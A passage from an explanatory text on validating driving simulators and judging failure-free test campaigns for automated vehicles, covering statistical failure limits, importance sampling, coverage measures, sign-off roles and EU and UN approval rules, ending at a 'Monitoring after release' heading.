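1. **State the use.** The simulator will help to decide whether the vehicle avoids a cut-in on a dry, straight motorway. It will not support claims about rain.
2. **Set the tolerances.** The team does this before it sees any comparison. Suppose it wants the crash boundary to be right to within half a metre. With brakes of about 5 m/s² and a closing speed of 10 m/s, an error of 0.25 m/s² in the braking moves the boundary by half a metre. At 15 m/s the same error moves it by 1.1 metres, so the tolerance for the whole range has to be about 0.1 m/s².
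3. **Validate the parts.** Engineers compare the simulated brakes with measured stops, the simulated radar with recorded detections, and the modelled drivers with recorded traffic.
4. **Validate the whole.** A test car meets a soft dummy vehicle on a track, at gaps on both sides of the predicted boundary. The team includes gaps that the simulator says are safe. A single run at 14 metres would expose the faulty brakes, while any number of runs at 10 metres would crash in both worlds and reveal nothing.
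5. **Bound the valid region.** If the track tests covered closing speeds of up to 12 m/s, simulated results above that speed can suggest further tests but cannot support a claim of safety.
6. **Revalidate after changes.** New tyres, a new sensor or a new version of the simulator can each move the boundary, so the team keeps a fixed set of track results to compare again.

The third step is worth doing even if the whole vehicle seems to match, as a braking test by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows. The simulated car stopped in 16 centimetres and the real one in 18. But the simulated car had approached at about two thirds of the real speed, so it should have stopped in less than half the real car's distance. Two errors had partly cancelled out, and they might not do so at another speed.

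Measurements also leave some uncertainty. Suppose the track tests show only that the real car brakes at between 4.7 and 5.3 m/s² and reacts after 0.45 to 0.55 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it needs a gap of between 13.9 and 16.1 metres. A simulated pass at 15.5 metres falls within that range, so the team should treat it as undecided.

European law asks for much of this. Part 4 of Annex III to the European Commission's 2022 regulation lists five properties that make a simulation credible:

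| Property | Meaning | Question for the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do, and the risks of using it | Can it represent a slow drift across the line? |
| Accuracy | How well it reproduces real data | Does the simulated car stop where the real one does? |
| Correctness | How sound its data and algorithms are | Does halving the time step change the result? |
| Usability | The training and experience its users need | Does the tester know that the model has only been checked on dry roads? |
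| Fit for purpose | How well it suits the ODD and the assessment | Do the checks cover motorway speeds? |

A simulator programmed to brake at 6 m/s² is correct if it does so without any coding error, but it is inaccurate if the real car brakes at 5 m/s². The regulation calls the check for correctness *verification* and the comparison with reality *validation*.

Manufacturers must set out their evidence in a "simulation handbook" covering the models' assumptions and limits, the origin of the data, the team's skills and the validation results. They must also store every version of the simulator that produced data for approval, carry the uncertainties through to the final results, and add safety margins to match. The regulation sets no numerical tolerances, so manufacturers choose and justify their own. The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests. This flexibility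 is reasonable because simulators and vehicles differ so much, but it relies heavily on the assessor's judgment. For example, a braking tolerance of 1 m/s² might look modest, but it would let through the error in the cut-in.

The regulation's own track tests could supply some of the comparison data. They must include cut-ins that a vehicle can avoid and ones that it cannot, at various speeds, gaps and sideways speeds.

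A new standard may make such assessments more consistent. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November 2026 on ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which sets out how to qualify a virtual test environment. Siddartha Khastgir, whose interviews with testing experts came up earlier, led the work with Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada. The standard qualifies an environment at three levels:

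- *Performance* concerns how the simulation itself behaves, which for the cut-in would include where the simulated car stops.
- *Development process* concerns how its makers built it, for instance whether they tested each release.
- *Usage* concerns what the testing team does with it. A well-made and accurate simulator would still give poor evidence if the team used it for closing speeds that nobody had validated.

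Manufacturers can use the result to support an application under UN Regulation 185, the new global rules for automated driving, but the result does not replace what those rules require.

### Generative world models

Most of the simulators described so far calculate each scene from geometry and equations of motion. A generative world model is instead a neural network trained on recorded driving to generate the next moment of sensor data from the previous moments and the ego vehicle's actions. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, has built a series of these models called GAIA. The chip maker Nvidia offers models called Cosmos, and Waymo has a world model that produces both camera and lidar (laser scanner) data.

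Unlike a replay, a world model can generate what the cameras would have captured after the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. It can also change a recorded cut-in from a clear day to dusk, or replace the car that cuts in with an unusual vehicle, without anyone building the scene by hand. Since perception caused the missed failures in the experiment with modular software, more realistic sensor data should be useful.

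Researchers usually measure realism by comparing large sets of real and generated clips. A common score, the Fréchet video distance, uses a neural network to extract features from each clip, then compares the average and spread of those features in the two sets. A good score means that the generated clips resemble real ones as a group, but any single clip may still be unrealistic. The score was also not designed to measure whether a car stops in the right distance.

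A physical error can be hard to see, as the cut-in shows. With a gap of 14 metres, the ego vehicle begins to brake when the other car is 9 metres away. Half a second later, the other car would look less than 3% larger if the ego vehicle braked at 5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². Every frame of both videos could look flawless, even though only one ends in a crash. Stocco and colleagues found something similar with their model car. The networks' steering commands were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and reality, but the simulated and real cars followed different paths.

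The mixed-reality tests had good results, but they also leave open whether the simulator can be trusted. They added virtual objects to real sensor data and used a real car, so they did not need to simulate the brakes.

Behaviour is probably the harder problem. Fleets record very few crashes, so a world model has little training data for the very situations testers care about. If nearly every recorded driver who cut in too close went on to speed up or swerve back, the model may make its simulated drivers do the same. The ADS would then look safer than it is, as it can with replayed traffic. The model may also let a car fade away or change shape when two vehicles come very close. A search algorithm would find these errors as readily as it finds a gap in a street barrier.

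Developers can still check a world model with the same steps as any other simulator. They can command a full stop from 30 m/s and use the lane markings that pass to work out the stopping distance, which should be 90 metres if the car brakes at 5 m/s² and 75 metres at 6 m/s². They can also reproduce a track test and compare when the ADS detects the other car and when it brakes in the simulator with when it did so on the track. Standards may take a while to cover world models. Wayve's policy lead, Daniel Quirke, welcomed ISO/PAS 34506 but told Highways News that the company hopes the specification will develop further to cover the latest simulation methods.

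## What a search that finds no failures shows

Suppose the developers have fixed every avoidable crash that the cut-in searches found, and the next searches find none. Suppose too that every simulated run ends exactly as it would on the road. The conclusions the team can draw then depend on how it chose the runs.

### The limit for random tests

Take 3,000 cut-ins drawn at random by exposure, so that each kind of cut-in appears in the tests as often as in real driving. Kalra and Paddock's calculation for miles also works for cut-ins. If the ADS fails in a share p of them, the 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of 3,000 independent runs without a failure has dropped to 5%:

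(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

The limit is therefore about 0.1% per run. For any large number of runs n, it is close to 3/n. The result means that an ADS with a failure rate above 0.1% would get through 3,000 runs without a failure less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the ADS's failure rate is below 0.1%.

A limit of 0.1% on the failure rate is fairly weak. If 1,000 cars each meet ten cut-ins a day, it still allows up to ten failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require 3 million runs without a failure, which would take three weeks on a hundred machines.

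A single failure in the 3,000 runs raises the limit to about 0.16%. If reviewers cannot agree whether a crash was avoidable, the cautious choice is to count it as a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies a similar principle when records don't make clear which kinds of failure occurred, calculating the confidence for each possibility and using the lowest.

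The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the team took 300 recorded cut-ins and made ten slight variations of each. If the variations of one recording nearly always pass or fail together, the team has in effect done 300 tests, and the limit is 1%. Schütt (2024), in *Exploration and Cluster-Based Analysis of Simulated Logical Scenarios*, observes that generated scenarios are often related or identical and add nothing to a test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works through the mathematics for tests that may depend on each other, including tests of autonomous vehicles. Under some starting assumptions, confidence in the limit stays at zero no matter how many tests succeed.

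### Why the limit does not apply to a search

A search chooses runs based on earlier results, so its runs are neither independent nor sampled according to exposure. Suppose that a search for small gaps spends 2,900 of its 3,000 runs on gaps under 15 metres and spreads the other 100 evenly over the rest of the test space. Suppose also that the ADS has a fault that causes a crash at gaps of 18 to 23 metres, but only when the other car drifts across at less than 0.6 m/s. The search has a 48% chance of missing the fault. If real cut-ins were spread evenly over the ranges, the fault would cause a crash in 0.6% of them, six times the 0.1% limit that 3/n appears to give. On average, 3,000 random runs would hit the fault about 18 times.

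Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) write in *Part-X* that it is an open question what to conclude when a search finds no failures, and that almost no search method provides an answer. Their own algorithm divides the test space into regions and fits a surrogate model to the results in each. It classifies a region as safe once even a pessimistic estimate from the model predicts no failure. It divides undecided regions again and runs more tests there. At the end, it estimates how much of the space produces failures and how likely it is that any failures exist.

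This is more useful than reporting only that no failures were found, but like other methods based on surrogate models, it can miss a fault confined to a narrow band of values. The result is also a share of the test space, and a region that takes up 1% of it may account for far more or less than 1% of real cut-ins.

Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) reported that practitioners were asking what a fuzzing campaign assures them of when it exposes no bugs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for random testing substantially understate the remaining risk when the fuzzer learns from its results. As the fuzzer learns, its chance of finding a given error rises, so its past rate of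 discovery is a poor guide to what the next test may find. An engineer who relied on those estimators might have to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. This result doesn't establish how large the error would be in driving, but searches for cut-ins adapt in the same way.

### Correcting for deliberate danger

Importance sampling lets a team test dangerous cut-ins more often than they occur and still estimate a failure rate. The team draws scenarios from a distribution q that favours danger, then weights each result by how much it oversampled that scenario:

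estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ fᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes, p(xᵢ) is the probability of the scenario in real driving, and q(xᵢ) is its probability in the tests. The formula doesn't work for an ordinary evolutionary search, because nobody knows how likely the search was to pick each scenario.

Suppose 1 in 2,000 cut-ins is dangerous, with a short gap and a high closing speed, and the team draws half of its 1,000 runs from this group. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.001. If 40 of them fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.001 / 1,000 = 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000 cut-ins.

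The estimate is accurate only if the exposure model, which supplies p, is accurate. If dangerous cut-ins really make up one in 500, the weights of the dangerous runs should be four times as large, and so should the estimate, since all 40 failures came from those runs. The simulation would not reveal this error, and extra runs would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

A missed failure region distorts the estimate even more. The 500 ordinary cut-ins in the example each have a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would add 0.002 to the estimate, fifty times its present total. Suppose an unknown fault causes a crash in one in 10,000 ordinary cut-ins, which makes the true failure rate 0.00014. About 95% of the time, the 500 runs will miss the fault and the team will report less than a third of the true rate. In most other cases, it will report about fifteen times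 the true rate. The estimate is unbiased, which means it would be right on average if the team repeated the test many times, but the team runs the test only once.

The 500 runs among ordinary cut-ins produced no failures, but the failure rate there could still be as high as 0.6%, which is 150 times the estimate. The usual measures of precision don't reflect this possibility, so with 40 failures the estimate appears accurate to within about 30%. The team should report the 0.6% limit beside the estimate.

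*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) argues that importance sampling, as vehicle developers practice it, is poor at discovering new kinds of failure when it relies heavily on known ones.

### Experiments with accelerated testing

The main experiments come from the University of Michigan. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) built simulated motorway traffic from recordings of real drivers, then made it slightly more dangerous. At each step, their program multiplies the probability of each manoeuvre a nearby car could make by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash, and adds up the results for each car. The car with the highest total may then make a dangerous move, while the others drive normally.

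Feng and colleagues changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres near the test vehicle, and the method works because they changed so few. The weight of a run is the product of the weights at every step. If each of 20 steps can change it by a factor of two, the weights of different runs can differ by a factor of a million, and a few runs will dominate the estimate.

The study tested two simple driving models in hostile traffic and in ordinary simulated traffic. For the first model, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 87,000 short tests in hostile traffic instead of 44 million in ordinary traffic, roughly 500 times fewer. For the second, it took about 23,000 instead of 141 million, roughly 6,000 times fewer. The weighted rates from hostile traffic also matched the ordinary simulation for each of five types of crash.

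The match shows that the weighting works, but both sides of the comparison used the same traffic model. The recordings came from dry motorways in daylight. No modelled driver could brake harder than 4 m/s², while the cut-in scenario allows 8 m/s². Crashes that required braking harder than 4 m/s² had zero probability in both simulations, so comparing the two could not reveal that these crashes were missing.

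Two years later, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when the other cars should drive dangerously. They discarded the uneventful steps from its training data, which were 99.3% of all steps in one experiment. On a simulated two-lane motorway, the evaluation took about 91,000 tests with the trained traffic, compared with 190 million with ordinary traffic.

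One variant learned from data that its own changing policy had collected. It caused more and more crashes during training, which looked like progress, but the resulting test underestimated the vehicle's crash rate. The researchers could see this because they had run about 234 million episodes of ordinary simulation for comparison. A team with a full ADS and a slow simulator could not run that check.

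They also drove a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. The estimates settled to within 30% after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. The calculated number for ordinary traffic was more than 20 million tests on each track. The claim that the method is up to 100,000 times faster is based on these figures. The experiments varied the road layout and the moving vehicles, but not the weather, roadworks or other conditions.

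Recorded driving contains very few crashes, so the dangerous part of any exposure model is the least certain. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, try to correct this by making simulated drivers occasionally overlook a neighbouring vehicle and adjusting the probabilities of such errors until the simulated mix of crashes resembles the official statistics. This is better than relying on the recordings alone, though different combinations of errors could produce the same statistics and test an ADS quite differently. Their printed formula for the dangerous moves also omits the share of normal driving that the text describes, so anyone who programmed it as printed would lose the main protection against missed failures.

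*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to Autoware Universe, an open-source ADS, and estimated 0.003 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier version of the study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), used about 3,500 test episodes over 936 hours of computing. The result is useful to anyone considering deploying Autoware, but it is an easy case for the method because roughly 10,000 miles of ordinary simulation would be enough to estimate a rate of one crash every 330 miles to within 30%.

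*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) adapts the sampling to the current situation at each step and reports more accurate estimates of failure probability than earlier techniques on four test systems. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a limited number of samples. Such guarantees account for random sampling error but not for errors in the exposure model.

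### Conditions outside the model

Suppose that 1% of real cut-ins lie outside the modelled space, for example because a lorry hides the other car, and that nothing is known about how the ADS handles them. In the worst case it fails in all of them. The limit from 3,000 clean random runs then becomes

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

Three million more runs inside the space would lower the overall limit only to 1.0%. If the team instead models the hidden cars and passes 30 random runs with them, the limit for that group drops from 100% to about 10%, and the overall limit drops to about 0.2%. The limit for each part has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the overall limit is at least 90%, not 95%.

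The worst case is pessimistic, since an ADS that copes with visible cars will probably cope with some hidden ones. An engineer can argue for a lower figure, but needs evidence other than the clean runs. The 1% is also an estimate. A team can get it by checking what share of recorded cut-ins its parameters cannot describe, if the recordings cover the whole ODD.

### What coverage measures count

Teams often report coverage alongside a clean result. For the cut-in, with each of the five ranges divided into ten bins, the common measures look like this:

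| Measure | Full coverage means | Fewest runs needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter bins | Every bin of every parameter has had a run | 10 | Combinations, and faults narrower than a bin |
| Pairs | Every allowed pair of bins has had a run | At least 100 | Faults that need three conditions at once |
| All combinations | Every allowed combination has had a run | About 94,000 | Faults between the tested values, and parameters nobody listed |
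| Behaviours shown | The ADS has done everything on a list, such as braking gently, braking hard and changing lanes | A handful | Behaviours not on the list, and the right behaviour at the wrong time |

The same 3,000 runs could cover 100% of the bins but no more than about 3% of the combinations, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses. Runs that cover every bin can still miss the fault at gaps of 18 to 23 metres, because a single run anywhere in a bin counts as covering it. None of these measures accounts for exposure or whether the ADS passed.

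Behaviour is harder to count than parameter values because somebody has to decide when two runs are different. The searches that Zhong and colleagues tabulate use several definitions of that difference, including the distance between inputs and the researchers' own judgement. Schütt groups simulated runs with similar measurements, then picks typical and extreme examples from the groups. Reviewers then have a short list to look at and can see when a thousand runs amount to a few dozen situations.

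*STADS* (2018), a paper on fuzzing, offers another definition of coverage: one minus the probability that the next test will show a new behaviour. A standard statistical estimate of that probability is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If six behaviours have each appeared once in 3,000 random cut-ins, the chance of a new one on the next run is about 0.2%, and coverage is about 99.8%. This measure at least changes when tests reveal unexpected behaviour, but it needs random runs for the same reason as the failure limit does.

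Liu and colleagues go further and convert coverage into a confidence figure. When the ADS passes one cut-in, their competency test sets the chance of a hidden failure in similar cut-ins to zero. The easier the case it passed, the wider the range of cut-ins this covers. The assumption is reasonable for plain braking, where a car that copes with a gap of 12 metres should cope with 14. But it fails for the tracker fault at 18 to 23 metres, which lies among the easier cases. The confidence figure therefore depends on an assumption about the ADS that the tests were supposed to check.

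### Fixing against the same scenarios

A test with no failures means less if the developers have already worked on its scenarios. Suppose that a vehicle fails 50 of 1,000 random cut-ins. The developers correct the causes of 25 failures and remove the other 25 with adjustments that work only in those exact situations. The vehicle now passes all the original cut-ins, but it would fail about 25 of 1,000 new random ones. Riedmaier and colleagues' warning about short, fixed lists of tests also applies to a large database if developers repeatedly receive the failures from it.

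Scores can rise even when nobody fixes anything. If a team tests 20 versions of the software, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and gives each one 300 random runs, each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, and the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is about 63%. Reporting that version with the usual upper limit of 1% on its failure rate would be misleading, because the team selected it for a result that was due to chance.

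Held-out scenarios guard against both problems. The team samples a set of scenarios in proportion to how often they occur on the road, keeps it from the developers, and runs it only on the version it intends to release. If that version fails and the developers learn why, those scenarios join the development set and the next version needs new ones. A program can easily generate new random scenarios, but held-out road recordings are harder to replace. New scenarios drawn from the same parameter ranges will also still miss any situations those ranges leave out.

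A second search team, with its own objective function and ideally its own list of parameters, can find some of those omissions. The overlap between the two teams' findings also helps estimate how many kinds of failure both missed. If one team finds 12 kinds, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, a simple estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one is missing. This calculation assumes that the teams search independently. If both objective functions reward small gaps, the teams will find mostly the same failures, and the estimate will be too low.

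### Do engineers trust clean results too much?

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking. In simulated cockpit experiments, people with such an aid missed problems it failed to flag, while people without one usually caught them. Engineers may make a similar mistake when a search finds no failures, because nothing prompts them to look further. But test engineers have more time than pilots and usually know how their tools work, so the experiments do not show how often engineers make this mistake. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups of engineers the same failure-free result, telling one group that the runs were random and the other that a search chose them, and asking both for the highest failure rate they consider plausible.

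The experts whom Song and colleagues interviewed at nine companies still tested vehicles on tracks and roads, which suggests that their employers do not accept simulation results without further checks.

Published research sometimes compares simulated and real crash rates without enough care. In 2021, Feng and colleagues estimated that their two driving models would travel 513,000 and 1.54 million miles between crashes, compared with an average of 479,000 miles for American drivers on highways. They therefore described the first model as about as safe as human drivers and the second as safer. But the human figure covers real roads with every kind of weather and driver, while the simulations covered only dry daylight traffic in which nobody brakes hard. The models also did not have to recognise anything through a camera.

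### The case for searching anyway

None of this shows that random testing is better. People who favour search argue that its purpose is to find failures, and that it finds ones nobody would have written down. The Michigan experiments support this argument. In one simulated crash, the test vehicle swerved left to avoid a car that was cutting in, just as that car moved back to the left. In another, a car cut in and forced the test vehicle to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second car moved across and caused a crash. An engineer writing cut-in scenarios would probably have included only the first car.

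Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence from a commercial product in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested a self-driving truck's planner in a motorway cut-in, with errors added to the other vehicle's perceived position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 random runs. Adaptive stress testing then produced a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a second method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs, produced nine crashes in 300. Including 1,000 training runs, each method used 1,300 runs in total, and both still found crashes that random testing had missed.

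The random result still supports a limit of 0.15% under the assumed position errors, and the search showed what kinds of crashes could occur within that limit. The 94.6% does not measure how often the truck would crash, because adaptive stress testing chose very unlikely errors and nearly all its crashes followed one pattern. The nine crashes from the other method involved more likely errors. Four were unavoidable given the truck's braking limits, so the developers can learn from the other five.

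A search that finds no failures is also stronger evidence if the team has checked that the search can find known faults. The team can put old faults back into the software, such as the tracker that reacts late to slow drifts, and count how many the search finds. If it finds 18 of 20, then finding no failures in the repaired version is encouraging, but that result still does not give a failure rate and covers only faults similar to the ones the team put back.

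Searches and random tests therefore need separate budgets of runs. Searches should get most of the runs while the developers are still fixing faults, and random runs matter most for the version they plan to release. Testing should also cover ordinary conditions. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand, and a search for extreme cut-ins could easily miss such situations.

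### Three ways to word the result

Here are three claims that the team might make about the cut-in, from too strong to defensible:

1. "The ADS handles motorway cut-ins safely. We searched 20,000 scenarios and found no failures." The number of scenarios sounds impressive but supports no failure rate, and "motorway cut-ins" includes many that the team never modelled.
2. "The ADS fails in fewer than 0.1% of cut-ins, with 95% confidence, because it passed 3,000 random tests." The arithmetic is right, but the claim leaves out where the exposure figures came from, whether the developers had seen the tests, and what the tests excluded.
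3. "This version had no avoidable crashes in 3,000 simulated cut-ins that its developers had not seen. We drew them independently from a model of recorded traffic on dry motorways in daylight. If that model and the simulator are accurate, the failure rate in such cut-ins is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. About 1% of recorded cut-ins did not fit the model. We have no evidence about those, so our limit for all cut-ins in the ODD is 1.1%. Ten searches of 2,000 scenarios each also found no avoidable crashes, but we do not derive a failure rate from them."

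## Signing off the evidence and learning from the road

Before the vehicle goes on sale, someone has to sign the claim about cut-ins, and other people need a chance to object. A team can improve its results without changing the vehicle. The toy vehicle crashes in about 11% of evenly spread cut-ins, but if the team raises the smallest gap in the test space from 5 to 15 metres, the share falls to about 3.4%. The change may be justified, since nobody could avoid many of the crashes at very short gaps, but whoever approves it should not be the person who promised a release date.

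### Who owns which decision

| Owner | Decides | How a poor decision makes the ADS look safer |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario owner | Situations, parameters, ranges and exposure figures | Leaves out cars hidden behind lorries |
| Search owner | Objective function, budget, seeds and changes during the search | Rewards only crashes that nobody could avoid |
| Simulator owner | Models, tolerances and the region where results are valid | Lets the simulated car brake too hard |
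| Release owner | Whether the evidence is sufficient, and under what conditions the vehicle may drive | Accepts unresolved crashes to meet a deadline |

Four different people should hold these roles, because each has reason to question the others' work. A search owner whose job is to find faults will object to ranges that exclude faults. The simulator owner should not report to the ADS developers, who would like to blame inconvenient crashes on the simulator.

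Dividing the work can also lead two owners to miss the same fault. The scenario owner may include slow drifts across the lane line and assume that the simulator reproduces the tracker's late reports. The simulator owner may leave those reports out, believing that nobody is testing slow drifts. The release owner therefore has to take responsibility for the whole argument and ask about such assumptions. A small company may not have four suitable people, but it can at least keep the release decision away from the developers and bring in an outside reviewer.

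The European Commission's 2022 regulation places responsibility on the manufacturer, which declares that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, meaning the processes, training and tools it uses to manage safety over the life of the ADS. Independent internal audits check that staff follow these processes, for example every two years, and the certificate for the safety management system lasts at most three years.

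Contractors complicate sign-off, particularly if one owns the simulator. In October 2026, Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency submitted a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), on approving an ADS separately from the vehicle. Separate approval could avoid repeated assessments, but the paper lists unclear legal responsibility and withheld information among the difficulties.

### A record that lets an outsider repeat the search

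An outsider needs the exact versions of the ADS, simulator, scenario file and search program, along with the settings, seeds and pass/fail rule. If engineers steered the search, the outsider also needs the log of their changes. The record should also describe the computers, because message timing can change the outcome of a run.

The simplest way to check the record is to have an engineer who took no part in the work use it to rerun one of the ten searches. With 2,000 scenarios and two settings of the ADS, that takes 4,000 simulations, or forty minutes on a hundred machines. If the simulator is fully repeatable, the new list of scenarios should match the original line by line, and the first difference shows where to look for something missing from the record.

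If the simulator is not repeatable, one different result changes what the search tries next, and two runs of the search soon produce different lists of scenarios. The engineer should then rerun the recorded scenarios instead of the search and count how many verdicts change.

A short sign-off record for the cut-in campaign could look like this. The version numbers and track tests are invented, like the rest of the example.

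| Item | Entry | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Version | ADS 7.3, simulator 12.1, scenario file 5 | Release owner |
| Test space | Five parameters with their written ranges; other car at 10 m/s or more; dry, straight motorway in daylight | Scenario owner |
| Known omissions | About 1% of recorded cut-ins do not fit the parameters, including those with hidden cars | Scenario owner |
| Search | Ten searches of 2,000 scenarios; seeds 1 to 10; objective and log of changes attached | Search owner |
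| Simulator | Braking within 0.1 m/s² of track measurements; checked at closing speeds up to 15 m/s | Simulator owner |
| Earlier crashes | 600 in total: 300 unavoidable, 60 implausible, 28 simulator errors, 200 fixed, 12 that did not recur and remain open | Independent reviewer |
| Final test | 3,000 random cut-ins unseen by the developers; no avoidable crashes; limit of 0.1% within the model and 1.1% overall | Independent reviewer |
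| Track tests | 24 cut-ins on both sides of the predicted crash boundary; all ended as predicted | Simulator owner |
| Objections | The reviewer wants the 12 open crashes explained before release | Independent reviewer |
| Decision | No release until engineers have explained the 12 crashes | Release owner |
| Reopen if | The ADS, sensors, tyres or simulator change, or a road incident falls outside the model | Release owner |

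The line for objections is worth having even if it is usually empty. Without it, the release owner could approve the vehicle despite 12 unexplained crashes, and later readers of the record would not know that a colleague had objected.

Under the EU regulation, the authority must keep the formal documents for at least ten years after production ends, and the manufacturer must keep its confidential analysis for ten. A simulator from 2026 may not run on computers in 2040, so the team should store the logs of individual runs as well as the software.

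### Approval in the European Union

The 2022 regulation would apply to the cut-in if the vehicle were, for example, a driverless lorry on a fixed motorway route between two depots. The manufacturer documents how it selected the nominal, critical and failure scenarios. It also describes its methods and results, how uncertain the results are, and how it interprets them. The authority makes spot checks to see whether the safety argument is logical and the test plans cover enough.

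The authority then chooses its own combinations of test parameters, such as the vehicle's speed and the type and position of the target. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the vehicle to a known list of tests. The authority must record the parameters so that others can trace and repeat the test. It can also ask for scenarios within the ODD that go beyond the regulation's minimum set.

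Approval can draw on simulation, track tests and road tests, but it "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including cut-ins if they can occur in the ODD. The manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains safely controlled in untested ODD conditions.

A few physical tests cannot establish a low failure rate. Even if twelve cut-in tests were chosen at random and none ended in a crash, the 95% upper confidence limit on the crash rate would be about 22%. Physical tests are much better at exposing a false assumption in the simulation, such as brakes that are stronger than the real ones.

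The European Commission's 2026 amendment, in force since 24 March, left the ban on approval by simulation alone unchanged. It did the following:

- It redefined automated valet parking and added an annex of requirements and tests for it.
- It revised the definitions of an ADS feature and of operational and tactical functions.
- It replaced one diagram about distances at turnings and crossings.
- It extended the manufacturer's duty to make safety arrangements from suppliers to every organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or deploying the ADS.

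For valet parking, the manufacturer also remains solely responsible for compliance, whoever operates the system. The amendment is a step towards large-scale sales of driverless vehicles, which had entered the EU market through a scheme limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type. The Commission wants to lift that limit for parking systems first.

### The new global rules

UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) 26 contain largely the same technical requirements but have different legal effects. Countries that apply the UN Regulation must follow it and recognise each other's approvals. The GTR is a non-binding template that each country can choose to put into national law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains. Both cover vehicles that do all the driving within their ODD, including those that sometimes ask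 a person to take over.

The UN forum for vehicle rules established the GTR on 24 June 2026. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, Britain and the EU, voted in favour and three countries abstained, according to the session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its members of the draft on 30 July, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027, although UN News reported in June that it would take roughly a month. A country can also give notice that it will not apply the regulation when it takes effect.

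Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the passages on scenarios and coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so its commentary deserves more caution than its quotations.

| Subject | What the regulation asks for | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Finding scenarios | A description of how the manufacturer identifies and generates nominal, critical and failure situations from data, expert knowledge and random methods | 5.3.2.13 (probably the GTR's number) |
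| Selecting scenarios | Coverage of reasonably foreseeable situations, including those that need a fallback response, and suitable ways of exploring the parameters | 7.3.2.14 |
| Measuring coverage | The method, metrics and targets used to show reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries | 7.3.2.16(a) |
| Combining evidence | A check that virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case | 8.3.2.1.2 |
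| Judging the safety case | Evidence with reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions, including those at and beyond the ODD's boundaries | 8.3.1.4(g) |

None of the quoted passages sets a numerical target. A team could choose an easy one, such as testing every pair of parameter bins, and reach it with about a hundred cut-ins. The assessor therefore has to decide whether the target was reasonable.

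Road testing is one of the three kinds of evidence that assessors must consider together, so Foretellix goes too far when it also reads the regulation to mean that miles driven are not evidence. A mileage total alone is little evidence of coverage, but recordings of those miles can show whether real drivers cut in the way simulated drivers do.

Adding the coverage percentages from the three kinds of evidence can overstate the total. If simulation covers 90% of the combinations and track tests cover 5%, the total may still be only 90%, because the track tests may repeat simulated cases. That repetition is useful for checking the simulator. In April, the European Commission proposed guidance on the same paragraph, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). Assessors would look at the operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and compliance with traffic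 rules, none of which would be enough by itself.

A UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the regulation relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits a technology that changes quickly, but it demands more of the assessor than the EU formula for cut-ins does. In September, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching assessment rule, and vice versa. It asked whether to keep, align, simplify or remove section 8, which contains the rule on combined evidence.

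### Monitoring after release

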